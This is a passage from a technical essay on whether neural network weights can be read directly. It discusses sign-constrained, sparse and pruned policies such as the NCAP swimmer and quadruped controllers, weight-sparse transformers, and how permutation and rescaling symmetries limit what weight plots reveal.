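for bends in both directions, and the head's torque switches between +w_osc w_ipsi and −w_osc w_ipsi. These are linear policies of the kind discussed earlier, with a single number that multiplies the angle of the joint in front, plus a fixed rhythm at the head. Only the two products matter. The weights (w_prop, w_osc, w_ipsi, w_contra) = (1, 1, 1, −1) and (2, 2, 0.5, −10) define the same straight-swimming policy, although their plots would look quite different. Ordinary ReLU networks have the same freedom to trade incoming weights for outgoing ones.

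Training on straight swimming doesn't correct the impression either. The inhibited muscle's sum is already below zero, where ReLU is flat, so the gradient for w_contra is zero and gradient-based training leaves it at −1. Its value would not reflect anything the swimmer has learned. A training method that makes random changes could push the weight to almost any negative value without affecting the reward.

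Steering can activate both B-neurons in the head at once, and w_contra may then affect the torque. With d = 0.8, v = 1 and w_ipsi = 1, the torque is −0.2 if w_contra is 0, −0.3 if it is −0.5, −0.2 if it is −1, and 0 if it is −2. So moderate inhibition increases the size of the torque, and strong inhibition cancels it. At the starting value of −1, deleting the connection would not change the torque, even in a turn.

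In this test, every direction predicted from the signs is correct, but the signs don't show which connections have any effect. For that, a reader also needs to know which units can be active at the same time, which the equations happen to show here.

### What the released code adds

*Macrocircuits*, a Neuromatch Academy teaching notebook by Lachi and Shilova, reproduces the released program for Swimmer NCAP. By default, the program creates four trainable weights, w_prop, w_osc, w_ipsi and w_contra, and switches off the speed and steering connections. Bhattasali, Zador and Engel report the same four parameters, so one of the four has no effect in the task, and the other three act only through two products.

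That last statement needs a correction, because the program uses a ReLU that also caps its output at 1. The function still never decreases, so the sign rule holds, but the products determine the torque only as long as no unit reaches the cap. For example, w_osc = 2 and w_ipsi = 0.5 have the same product as two weights of 1. With the first pair, the head's B-neuron would receive 2, output 1, and produce a torque of 0.5, whereas the second pair produces a torque of 1. So (1, 1, 1, −1) and (2, 2, 0.5, −10) are exactly equivalent in the paper's equations but not in the program.

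The stored weights can also mislead a reader, because they can have the wrong sign. The program replaces any such value with zero each time it uses the weight. A value of −0.3 for w_prop in the weight file would therefore mean a missing connection, not an inhibitory one.

For the six-link body, the program divides each joint angle by 2π/6 radians, or 60 degrees, so the half bend in the example above is 30 degrees. The policy uses only the joint angles and a clock, not the other 18 observations, which are link velocities.

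### What training showed

Bhattasali, Zador and Engel compared the four-parameter circuit with an MLP of 73,226 parameters, training each with ten random seeds. The MLP's size matches a network with 23 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and five outputs, plus five parameters that probably set the exploration noise for each joint. The circuit could already swim well before it was trained. It then learned from far less experience than the MLP and ended up about as good.

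The good start affects what a reader can learn from the weights. With every magnitude at 1, each joint behind the head receives a torque equal to the angle of the joint in front, which is already a workable way to swim. The designers chose the wiring and the signs, and training could not change either, so a reader who works out from the signs that bends travel backwards has recovered the designers' plan. The swimmer learned only the magnitudes, which for straight swimming amount to two numbers.

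The experiments that removed parts of the design are more informative about signs. Without the sign constraints, the sparse circuit failed to learn, but a densely connected version without them did learn. So this sparse circuit needs fixed signs to learn to swim, though swimming does not require them in general.

A possible reason is that the program's unconstrained version starts each weight at +1 or −1 with equal probability. If w_prop starts at −1, the B-neurons behind the head receive only negative sums, because the split angle readings are never negative. Their outputs and gradients are then zero, so gradient-based training can't activate them. The same happens to the head if w_osc starts at −1. With four shared weights, only one of the 16 combinations has the signs the designers chose, though the network could still learn with a few of the others. Without sharing, the same body has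 30 weights, and a single inactive B-neuron stops the wave on its side from reaching the joints behind it, whereas in a dense network a signal can take another route.

Work on much larger sparse networks supports this. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied an image classifier, ResNet50, with 90% of its connections removed. A standard method that alternates dense and sparse training reached 74.7% accuracy. They then kept only the resulting pattern of connections and retrained from new starting weights. The network reached 74.9% when those weights had the learned signs and random sizes, but only 70.9% when they had the learned sizes and random signs, hardly better than the 70.6% from entirely random weights. Networks with a dense phase settled on stable signs early, but networks that were sparse from the start did not. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) similarly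 reports that late sign corrections happen mainly while the network is dense.

The retrained classifiers started with the right signs and then learned new weight sizes, so these accuracy figures show that signs are enough to begin training successfully. They don't establish whether a person could work out what the finished classifier does from its signs.

The shared weights also let the swimmer's circuit transfer to bodies of other lengths, as Bhattasali, Zador and Engel found. A longer body needs only more copies of the same module, and a reader's explanation of that module still applies. An MLP trained on six links has the wrong number of inputs and outputs for a swimmer with 12 links, which has 11 joints and 47 observations. A reader would have to interpret a new MLP for each body.

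Changes in the surroundings are harder for the circuit to handle. *Neuro-Modulating Architecture Priors (NMAP) for Context-Dependent Reconfiguration of Locomotory Circuits* (2026) trained it in water with patches of "land" that were 50 times as viscous. The worm itself switches between swimming and crawling, but the circuit settled on a single compromise gait for both. The paper then added a recurrent network that tracks how the joints lag behind one another and adjusts the gain and bias of each module. The improved swimmer switched gaits, but its module weights alone no longer determine how a module responds, because the response also depends on the added network, whose weights are not readable. Wabartha and Pineau's readable sub-policies had the same problem, because a large network selected them.

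Bhattasali, Zador and Engel's evidence for interpretability is a video of the units' activity as the swimmer moves. The video records activations and does not test whether a reader can predict anything from the weights. The case for reading this circuit rests on its equations, which are simple enough to check by hand.

The paper also shows that an ordinary ReLU MLP with hidden layers of 12, 10 and 10 units can contain the whole circuit. The first layer would hold ten half-readings of angle and two oscillator signals, the second ten B-neurons, and the third ten muscles. Only 30 of the 220 weights between these layers would then be nonzero. A dense network can therefore compute the same policy, but the circuit is readable because most connections are absent and the remaining ones have known ends and signs.

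### Networks with only non-negative weights

A simpler way to make all paths agree in sign is to forbid negative weights. Every path is then positive, so no output falls when an input rises. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, applied this constraint to classifiers of handwritten digits and news texts, and argued that it makes a network's operation easier to interpret. The usual explanation is that hidden units can no longer cancel one another. Each unit adds up parts of its input, and later units add up the results.

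The constraint limits which functions a network can represent, and with ReLU the limit is severe. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a controller that responds strongly to a small tilt and then levels off. Activation functions with an upper limit avoid this problem, though they can be hard to train. They also prove that a ReLU network with at least four layers can approximate any non-decreasing function if its weights are all negative or zero. With four layers, the output still never decreases because the four negative weights along each path have a positive product.

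Kirtas, Tsampazis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a non-negative policy on a version of CartPole with a four-wheeled cart. The network has two hidden layers of ten units, 160 weights in total, and its ReLU has a ceiling of 2. They chose the ceiling to make the pictures clearer, but it also means the network is no longer limited to convex functions. Over five runs, the policy kept the pole up for an average of 140.4 steps out of 195. Two other ways of keeping the weights non-negative averaged 89 and 58.2 steps. The comparison didn't include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much the constraint lowers performance.

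Kirtas and colleagues plot the network's weights and interpret them. In the first matrix, the column for the pole's angle is roughly the inverse of the column next to it, large where the other is small. They connect this with an inverse relation between the pole's angle and the cart's position. But by their own numbering, the neighbouring column is for the cart's velocity, so they seem to have had some trouble matching columns to quantities even though they built the network.

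More fundamentally, the sign rule gives the direction of each score but doesn't determine the action. The policy chooses between two scores that both rise with the pole's angle, and its last step, comparing them, brings back the cancellation that the constraint was supposed to remove. If the forward score is 3θ and the backward score is θ + 1, where θ is the angle scaled to run from 0 to 1, the policy prefers to go forward when θ is above 0.5. If the two scores are swapped, it prefers to go backward for the same angles, even though every weight is still positive.

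The same comparison probably explains how Chorowski (2012), in *Learning understandable classifier models*, could prove that a three-layer network with no negative weights can label any set of points in every possible way. The difference between two outputs that never fall as their inputs rise can do this, but one such output alone cannot, because it can never give a lower value to a point whose coordinates are all higher.

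To find out which observation matters most, Kirtas and colleagues froze the trained weights, set all four observations to 0.5, and adjusted the observations to make one action as likely as possible. Only the pole's angle changed much, going to 1 for the forward action and close to 0 for the backward one, as anyone familiar with the task would guess. This is good evidence about the policy, but it comes from running the network and following its gradients, and the same procedure works on a network with mixed signs.

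Designers can make the guarantee cover the final comparison of scores as well as the scores themselves. *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (2025) describes a network with positive weights, capped ReLUs and a final comparison of scores, in which each option's score never falls as that option's own state rises. Any such network gives a switch-type policy, which roughly means that an option the policy favours stays favoured when its own state increases. A reader therefore knows this about the policy's actions before looking at the individual weights.

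Nguyen and colleagues restrict only the later part of a classifier. The early layers can have weights of either sign and lead to a small layer of features. After that layer, all weights are positive, apart from a multiplier on each feature and each output whose sign is learned in training. They argue that this keeps the most useful property of a linear model: a person can say whether an output rises or falls with a feature without knowing the values of the other features. On a task of sorting immune cells into 20 types, the network classified 90.2% of cells correctly, compared with 88.9% for a decision tree of depth five and 99.6% for a tree of depth 17, which is too deep to read. On images, the loss in accuracy relative to a standard network ranged from 0.2 points for skin lesions (73.3% against 73.5%) to 14 points for scans of organs. But the features have no names. A reader can see from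 the signs that an output rises with feature 4, but needs a separate study of which cells activate feature 4 to know what it represents.

Constraining the signs of weights may also leave fewer units to read. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits*, a classifier with non-negative weights ended up with many silent hidden units, which could be removed. The unconstrained version was only slightly more accurate.

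Control engineers mostly want such networks for their guarantees, not their readability. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses controllers that respond in one direction to make safety checks feasible for larger systems. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) requires each controller's output to rise with the voltage deviation, but its stability result also requires the slope to stay below a limit. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), a shop's best order changes by at most one unit for each unit of stock, which monotonicity alone does not guarantee. The slope depends on the sizes of the weights along every active path, so a reader with only the signs can't check either limit.

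## Sparse wiring, chosen by a designer or found by training

A fixed sign shows which way a connection pushes, but not what the units at its ends stand for. Missing connections can help a reader work that out. If a hidden unit receives input only from the knee sensor of a robot's left hind leg and the pressure sensor in the same foot, a reader knows roughly what the unit deals with before looking at any numbers. In a dense layer, every unit has the same neighbours, so only its weights distinguish it from the others, and those differ from one training run to the next.

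A robot with 40 observations has 780 possible pairs of them, so each unit in a layer of 256 could have a different pair.

This only works if the few neighbours have names or the reader can trace them back to something that does. The wiring also has to be the same in every trained copy, as it is when a designer fixes it before training. Even then, the wiring shows only the unit's subject, and the reader needs the weights to find its function. The unit attached to the knee and the foot, for example, might respond to a bent knee under load or to a straight knee without load.

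### A controller for a four-legged robot

Quadruped NCAP, Bhattasali and colleagues' controller for a four-legged robot, is based on models of the spinal cord in cats and mice. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram for a mammal, so each unit represents a population of neurons, and training has to determine the connections that the biology doesn't specify.

The robot has three joints in each leg. The policy outputs a target position for every joint, and a separate low-level controller turns the target into a torque:

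τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint's position, q̇ is its velocity, and k_p and k_d are constants.

The policy's central component is a rhythm generator. Each leg has two units called half-centres, one for flexion (bending the leg) and one for extension (straightening it). They inhibit each other, so their activity alternates. Excitatory connections between legs make the legs move together, and inhibitory ones make them alternate. As a single command rises from 0 to 1, the gait changes from a walk to a trot and then to a bound.

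A feedback layer connects each leg's sensors to that leg's half-centres. A pattern layer connects the half-centres to the leg's joint targets.

| Part | Starting weights | Signs | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm generator | Tuned by hand | Fixed | No |
| Feedback with known effects (leg load and position) | Rough sizes | Fixed | Yes |
| Feedback with unknown effects | Zero | Free | Yes |
| Pattern layer | Rough sizes | Fixed | Yes |

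Bhattasali and colleagues also kept the command fixed for each task. Otherwise, training usually produced the bound, the fastest gait, even when the task called for a slow walk.

In its compact form, the controller has 92 parameters, against 79,372 for the MLP. Each leg has ten readings, and the policy splits each reading into a positive and a negative part, as in the worm-inspired swimmer. Connecting these 20 half-readings to two half-centres takes 40 weights, and connecting the half-centres to three joints takes six more. Left and right legs share weights but front and hind legs do not, which gives 2 × 46 = 92. Since these connections account for every parameter, the count seems to leave out the frozen rhythm generator, which is also needed to predict the gait.

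If every half-reading could connect to every half-centre, and every half-centre to every joint, the two layers would have 736 weights. Keeping only the connections within each leg cuts this to 184, and sharing weights halves that to 92. Within a leg, however, the feedback layer allows every possible connection, so its weights are readable because both ends of each connection are named, not because connections are missing.

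### Reading the quadruped's weight plots

Bhattasali and colleagues plot the compact controller before and after training but do not interpret any individual weight in words. The values below are invented to show how a reader could interpret such weights.

The pattern layer is the easy part to read, because anyone who knows the state of the half-centres can predict the joint targets with little arithmetic. Suppose a joint has a weight of −0.6 from the flexor and 0.4 from the extensor. A target of 0 is the standing pose, and −1 and 1 are the joint's limits. The flexor outputs 0 when quiet and between 0.5 and 1 when active. The target is then between −0.3 and −0.6 while only the flexor is active, and at most 0.4 while only the extensor is active.

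Anyone interpreting the feedback layer has to consider the weights on the two halves of each reading together. With weights of 0.5 on the positive half and −0.5 on the negative half, a reading q contributes 0.5q. With 0.5 on both, it contributes 0.5|q|, so the half-centre responds to the size of the reading but not its direction.

The readings also overlap. The policy observes each joint's position, velocity and torque, but torque is itself determined by position, velocity and target, as the formula above shows. Training can therefore partly shift weight from one reading to the others, as with the duplicate sensors discussed earlier.

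The effect on the gait is harder to work out because the flexor is an oscillator with an internal variable that falls while the unit is active and recovers while it is quiet. The unit switches when this variable crosses a threshold, and input from the sensors moves the thresholds. The same input can therefore have a large effect at one moment in the step and almost none at another, and the sign rule for feedforward networks is not enough to determine whether it lengthens or shortens the step.

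The free feedback weights are the most interesting because they start at zero and the designers did not choose their signs. A weight that is clearly positive after training may help the controller earn reward, or it may have drifted there, since the controller learned by random search, which can also move weights that have no effect on the reward. A single plot can't separate the two cases. Checking which free weights have the same sign across several trained copies could, because each weight joins the same two quantities in every copy. Bhattasali and colleagues trained ten copies but do not report this comparison.

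### One weight split into several

During training the controller has 708 parameters, not 92. Bhattasali and colleagues found that it learned better when they replaced each weight with several that add up to it:

w = w′₁ + w′₂ + … + w′ₖ

All the parts multiply the same input and feed the same output, so only their sum affects the policy. Adding them together after training gives the compact form without changing the computation.

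The paper presents this as an empirical finding and calls for a better theoretical explanation. Part of the benefit may come from larger steps. Gradient descent moves every part of a weight by the same amount, so a weight made of eight parts moves eight times as far in one update as an undivided weight would.

A plot of all 708 parameters is misleading even though every row and column has a name. A weight of 0.3 could appear as two parameters, 0.1 and 0.2, or as 0.9 and −0.6. In the second case, the plot shows a large red circle and a medium blue one for what is a weak positive connection in the controller. Only the summed plot shows the connection's actual strength.

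Adding up the parts is exact because these layers are linear. With a ReLU after each part, the sum would be wrong. For an input of 1, the parts 0.9 and −0.6 would give 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 instead of 0.3. The same method therefore can't compress the hidden layers of an MLP.

### How much the designer put in

The design sacrifices little performance. In simulation, Quadruped NCAP did slightly worse than the MLP on flat ground, but on the hardest task, running over bumpy ground, it reached its final level about 8 million time steps sooner than the MLP did. On the physical robot, the MLP fell immediately, while Quadruped NCAP walked in most trials. Its small size doesn't explain these results, since MLPs did worse as Bhattasali and colleagues made them smaller.

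As with the swimmer, the main objection to calling it interpretable is that the reader recovers what the designer built in. The alternation between legs comes from hand-set weights that training did not change. The designers also chose which sensors connect to which half-centres and which way each half-centre moves the joints. Even an untrained copy stayed upright on the real robot and made slight walking movements. A reader could conclude that the flexor bends the leg from a plot of the untrained network as well as from a plot of the trained one.

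This may be enough for an engineer who wants to know that training has left the design intact. It's much weaker evidence that people can discover what a network has learned. A useful test would give some readers the trained plot and others the untrained one, and ask both groups how the trained robot walks.

### Policies built from the worm's touch circuit

When someone taps the dish of a *C. elegans* worm, the worm moves forward or backward. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, took the circuit behind this reflex, kept its wiring, and trained its other parameters for control tasks. In the worm, the sensory neuron PLM responds to touch near the tail. In their cart-pole controller, PLM is active when the pole leans one way, and a neuron called AVM is active when it leans the other way. The circuit's input and output neurons have known meanings in every trained copy,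 but the designers assign those meanings, which change with the task.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, describe the circuit as 11 neurons with 28 synapses, which leaves 77% of the possible connections absent. That is few enough to draw on one page. The synapses, however, are more complicated than ordinary weights. The current through a chemical synapse is

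I = ω g (E − V)

where ω is the trained strength, g rises with the sending neuron's activity, and V is the receiving neuron's voltage. E is 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse and −90 for an inhibitory one. When V is −70, an inhibitory synapse has a driving force of −20, and when V is −20, it has one of −70. The sign stays the same, but the effect is three and a half times as strong. The circuit also has electrical synapses, whose current depends on the difference between the two neurons' voltages. They excite the receiving neuron when its voltage is the lower one and inhibit it when its voltage is the higher one, so a weight plot can't give them a fixed colour.

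On the half-cheetah, which has 17 observations, Hasani and colleagues added a trained linear layer that compresses the observations into two numbers. The sensory neurons therefore represent mixtures of observations, and a reader has to work out those mixtures from the added layer before interpreting the circuit. The circuit scored 2,587, compared with 1,272 for an MLP with the same number of cells. Randomly wired circuits of the same size also beat the MLP, scoring 1,743, so the worm's wiring explains only part of the advantage. All three scores are well below the roughly 5,000 points that linear policies have reached on a similar task. On two simpler tasks, the circuit came close to the MLP, and randomly wired circuits did far worse.

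Hasani and colleagues explain the trained units mostly from their activity. They trained the circuit to park a small rover and recorded each neuron's activity. A neuron called AVA was most active during right turns. But they had connected AVA to the right-turn output when they set up the task, so its role in right turns is again partly the designers' decision.

They also propose a rule for classifying how a neuron contributes to an output, based on how often the two activities move in the same direction and how often they move in opposite directions. As printed, a neuron is a positive contributor if the first count is more than half the second, and a negative one if the second is more than half the first. An even split would satisfy both conditions, and no active neuron could fall into the third category, for neurons whose role changes over time. They place two neurons in that category, so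 they must have used different thresholds. The classification also depends on the parking manoeuvre, so a different route could change it.

### Measuring how separate the units' roles are

By 2020 the same research group had moved from the worm's exact wiring to a general four-layer layout: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) compared this design with a small dense network and four recurrent ones to see how far each unit has its own role.

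They ran each policy and fitted a small decision tree that predicts a unit's activity from the state of the world. Each path through the tree is a condition, for instance that the pendulum is nearly upright and swinging clockwise. Their most useful measure, the mutual information gap, compares the two units whose activity is most informative about each condition. A large gap means that one unit carries the information, rather than several sharing it.

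| Task | Sparse four-layer policy | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Driving from camera images | 0.39 | 0.14 |

On the first two tasks, the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.04 for the sparse policy). The driving result is much clearer, but Wang and colleagues give no spread for it. Two other measures of separation gave less consistent rankings. Sparsity did not clearly reduce capability. The sparse policy had the highest average return on the half-cheetah but did somewhat worse than the dense network on the pendulum.

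Some neurons took on roles that nobody designed. One command neuron in the half-cheetah network followed the phases of the gait. Another was most active when the half-cheetah was about to trip or flip forward, so it could serve as a warning signal.

These roles came from recorded activity, and the wiring would have been little help in finding them. In the pendulum policy, each interneuron sends output to three of the four command neurons, so the command neurons have largely the same neighbours. In the half-cheetah, the 17 observations first pass through a dense layer of 256 units, and in the driving task the inputs come from an image network, so in both cases the sensory neurons don't correspond to named inputs. Wang and colleagues counted the length and number of the conditions instead of testing people, because an earlier study had found that people take longer over larger explanations.

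### Pruning a dense policy

Pruning is a better answer to the objection, because it starts from a dense network whose wiring no one chose. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) trained a policy, deleted the 20% of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights.

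Pruning removed entire columns from the first weight matrix. In CartPole, only the pole's angle and angular velocity kept any connections. The two-legged Walker2D reached full performance with 11 of its 22 observations, and the four-legged Ant with 22 of 28. In a maze game with 1,200 binary inputs, pruning removed the inputs for enemies on squares they could never reach. In a simplified Space Invaders, the only enemy-bullet inputs that remained were for bullets about to hit the player.

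An empty column in a weight plot means that the sensor has no effect on the action, whatever the observation. This is one of the firmest conclusions such a plot supports. Vischer and colleagues also checked that the remaining inputs were enough for the task by training new dense networks on them alone. These networks learned the maze as fast as networks given all the inputs.

The deleted inputs may still matter. Vischer and colleagues argue that the cart's position and velocity add nothing in CartPole, because the laws of motion are the same in every steadily moving frame. But the track has ends, and when Lechner and colleagues gave their worm circuit only the pole's angle and angular velocity, it kept the pole up while drifting slowly toward one of them. They therefore switched to a version that observes the cart's position. The pruned policy shows which sensors are enough to earn the reward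 in the time allowed, but an engineer might want more from the controller.

Because the sizes of weights depend on units, pruning would also tend to remove sensors with large readings first, such as the cart's position. But units can't fully explain which sensors were removed. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, pruning kept the two angular velocities and removed the sines and cosines of the angles, which take smaller values.

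Starting weights also affect what pruning removes. A common scheme gives larger starting weights to layers with few inputs, which protects the first layer of a small control policy from pruning. Vischer and colleagues got clear results on these tasks after dividing the first layer's starting weights by ten, but with still smaller starting weights, pruning removed too much of the layer.

These findings concern only the first weight matrix, whose columns correspond to named inputs. Vischer and colleagues leave open whether the surviving connections in later layers mean anything, and suggest that pruning whole hidden units might make those layers easier to interpret.

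### Penalising long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tried to sort the hidden units too. Their agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding three moving balls. It observes eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and to each ball. The policy is an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

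They gave every unit a position on a drawing of the network and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × sum over all connections of (length × |weight|)

The penalty is larger for longer connections, and λ sets how much it counts. The program also periodically swaps the positions of units in the same layer if this lowers the penalty. A unit's position determines how heavily its connections are penalized, but has no direct effect on what the network computes.

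With a strong enough penalty, the second and third weight matrices split into two nearly separate groups of connections, one for horizontal moves and one for vertical moves. Nobody assigned the units in the second hidden layer to either group, but a reader can tell which kind of move each unit serves by following its connections to the actions. Units in the first hidden layer still served both groups.

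The distance penalty lowered the return by 13.7% at the strength where the groups first appeared in some runs, and by 20.6% on average at the strength where they appeared in every run. An ordinary penalty on weight size, which ignores distance, lowered the return in a similar way, so sparsity is probably responsible for most of the loss. Soligo and colleagues could delete 85% of the sparse policies' parameters without a further drop, while ordinary policies got worse once more than 10% were gone.

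To check what each group does, the researchers overwrote all its weights and biases with −5. Disabling one group stopped the agent from moving left or right, and disabling the other stopped it from moving up or down. But each group appears to include the output units for its own two actions, so changing those outputs alone could have blocked the moves. A better sign that the groups are independent is that the agent did not collide with the balls more often after losing one, though it rarely reached the goal.

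### Transformers with few nonzero weights

The largest experiments with sparse wiring use language models, not controllers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

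They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that still performs well when every other unit is held at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicts code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. An early layer computes two signals. One is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark closes the string. The components involved have a total of 41 connections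 to the rest of the network, few enough for a reader to check every one.

A reader can understand the units in this trained network even though no designer assigned their roles and another training run might not reproduce them. This counts against the assumption that units need fixed meanings to be readable.

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket when it needs two. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a plot, because the prediction could have failed.

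Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. That might be practical for a policy network with tens of thousands of parameters, but Gao and colleagues did not try control tasks. Interpreting each circuit took them about a day of work, and they chose the circuits that looked simplest. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some units still take part in several tasks.

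It is also unclear whether the circuits describe the models they come from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed about 30 units for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

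Units could also change roles when the search removed their neighbours. One unit was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time in sentences with two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits extracted from it nearly always chose the wrong one. Drori criticises the search, not sparse training. A reader who studies only the extracted circuit is studying a different network from the full model, much like someone who reads a decision tree distilled from a network.

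### Testing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. A language model reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at where the weight matters. One function picks out the words "import" and "from".

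To score a guess about a weight's function, they delete the weight everywhere except where the function applies, then do the reverse. Suppose deleting the weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 10 units, restoring it only where the function applies removes 8 of them, and restoring it only elsewhere removes 1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. A function that applies to more than half of the text doesn't count. The strictest test also requires the score to hold reliably across ten new samples of text.

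| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The dense models also show why descriptions need to be tested on new text. More than a tenth of their weights seemed to have a simple description at first, but almost none of those descriptions still worked on new text. The percentages depend on which language model writes the functions, varying by up to about 30 points under the looser tests, but the order of the four models stays the same.

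The percentages cover only nonzero weights, and about 98% of the weights in the sparse story model are zero. Out of 10,000 positions in its matrices, roughly 200 hold a nonzero weight, of which 19 pass and 181 fail. In the dense model, all 10,000 positions hold a nonzero weight, of which 150 pass and 9,850 fail. The dense model therefore has more weights with a reliable description, but the sparse model is easier to understand, mainly because it has so few weights left to explain.

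Even a weight that passes is only partly explained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The descriptions also come from running the model with and without the weight, so someone reading only the matrix might not have found any of them.

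## Interchangeable hidden units in dense networks

Every hidden unit in a dense layer has the same neighbours, so two units can trade places, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. Bhattasali and colleagues' caption argues in part that the rows and columns of an MLP's hidden weights have no fixed meanings. This permutation symmetry proves that part, but it doesn't prove that nobody can read the weights.

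### Reordering the units

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. One hidden unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and an outgoing weight of 2. The other has incoming weights (0, 3) and an outgoing weight of −1. The network computes

y = 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, 3x₂)

Swapping the two units swaps the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second, and the sum has the same two terms in a different order. In general, a reordering P turns W₁ into PW₁, b₁ into Pb₁ and W₂ into W₂P⁻¹. The activation function f acts on each unit separately, so f(Pz) = P f(z), and P⁻¹ cancels P:

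W₂P⁻¹ f(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁)

A hidden layer of m units has m! possible orderings, and each layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply. The small MLP that can contain the worm-inspired swimmer's circuit, with hidden layers of 12, 10 and 10 units, has 12! × 10! × 10! orderings, or about 6.3 × 10²¹. The robot's MLP, with two hidden layers of 256 units, has about 10¹⁰¹⁴.

These numbers alone don't show that training produces different orderings. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) supplies the two missing facts. Common ways of drawing starting weights treat all units in a layer alike, so reordering the units gives an equally likely set of starting weights. Gradient-based training from the reordered weights then makes the same updates in the reordered positions. If one training run produces a CartPole network in which hidden unit 7 responds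 to a pole leaning right, another run is equally likely to produce the same network with that unit in position 8 or 112. A row's position therefore doesn't indicate what the row stands for.

The proof assumes that each copy starts from its own random weights. Copies that share their starting weights may keep matching units in the same positions. According to *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), earlier work found that two networks trained from the same starting weights, but with the data in a different order, can be averaged weight by weight with little loss. Averaging would probably fail if matching units were in different positions.

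### Scales and signs

ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive number λ, max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ has no effect on the output. In the small network above, multiply the weights (1, −1) by 10 and the weights (0, 3) by 0.1, adjust the outgoing weights to match, and swap the units:

| Network | Row 1 | Row 2 | Outgoing weights | Output at x = (3, 1) |
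|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (0, 3) | (2, −1) | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| B | (0, 0.3) | (10, −10) | (−10, 0.2) | −3 + 4 = 1 |

A and B give the same output for every input, but their weight plots look very different. The unit that responds only to x₂ has the largest first-layer weight in A and the smallest nonzero one in B. Since λ can be any positive number, every ReLU network with a working hidden unit has infinitely many equivalents, even without reordering the units.

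In practice, scale is less arbitrary than order, because training constrains scale. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar point out in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) that symmetries can impose conservation laws on training. For a ReLU unit trained in very small gradient steps, the sum of its squared incoming weights and squared bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights, stays at its starting value. A penalty on all squared weights and biases pushes this difference toward zero. Networks trained in the same way therefore tend to have similar scales, and a weight reader can come to rely on that similarity.

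Tanh units have a sign-flip symmetry but no rescaling symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Two layers of 256 tanh units have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of flips for each ordering of the units. The sign of a weight between two hidden tanh units therefore depends on an arbitrary choice at each end. Flipping a unit changes exactly two signs on every path through it, so the product of the signs along any path from input to output stays the same.

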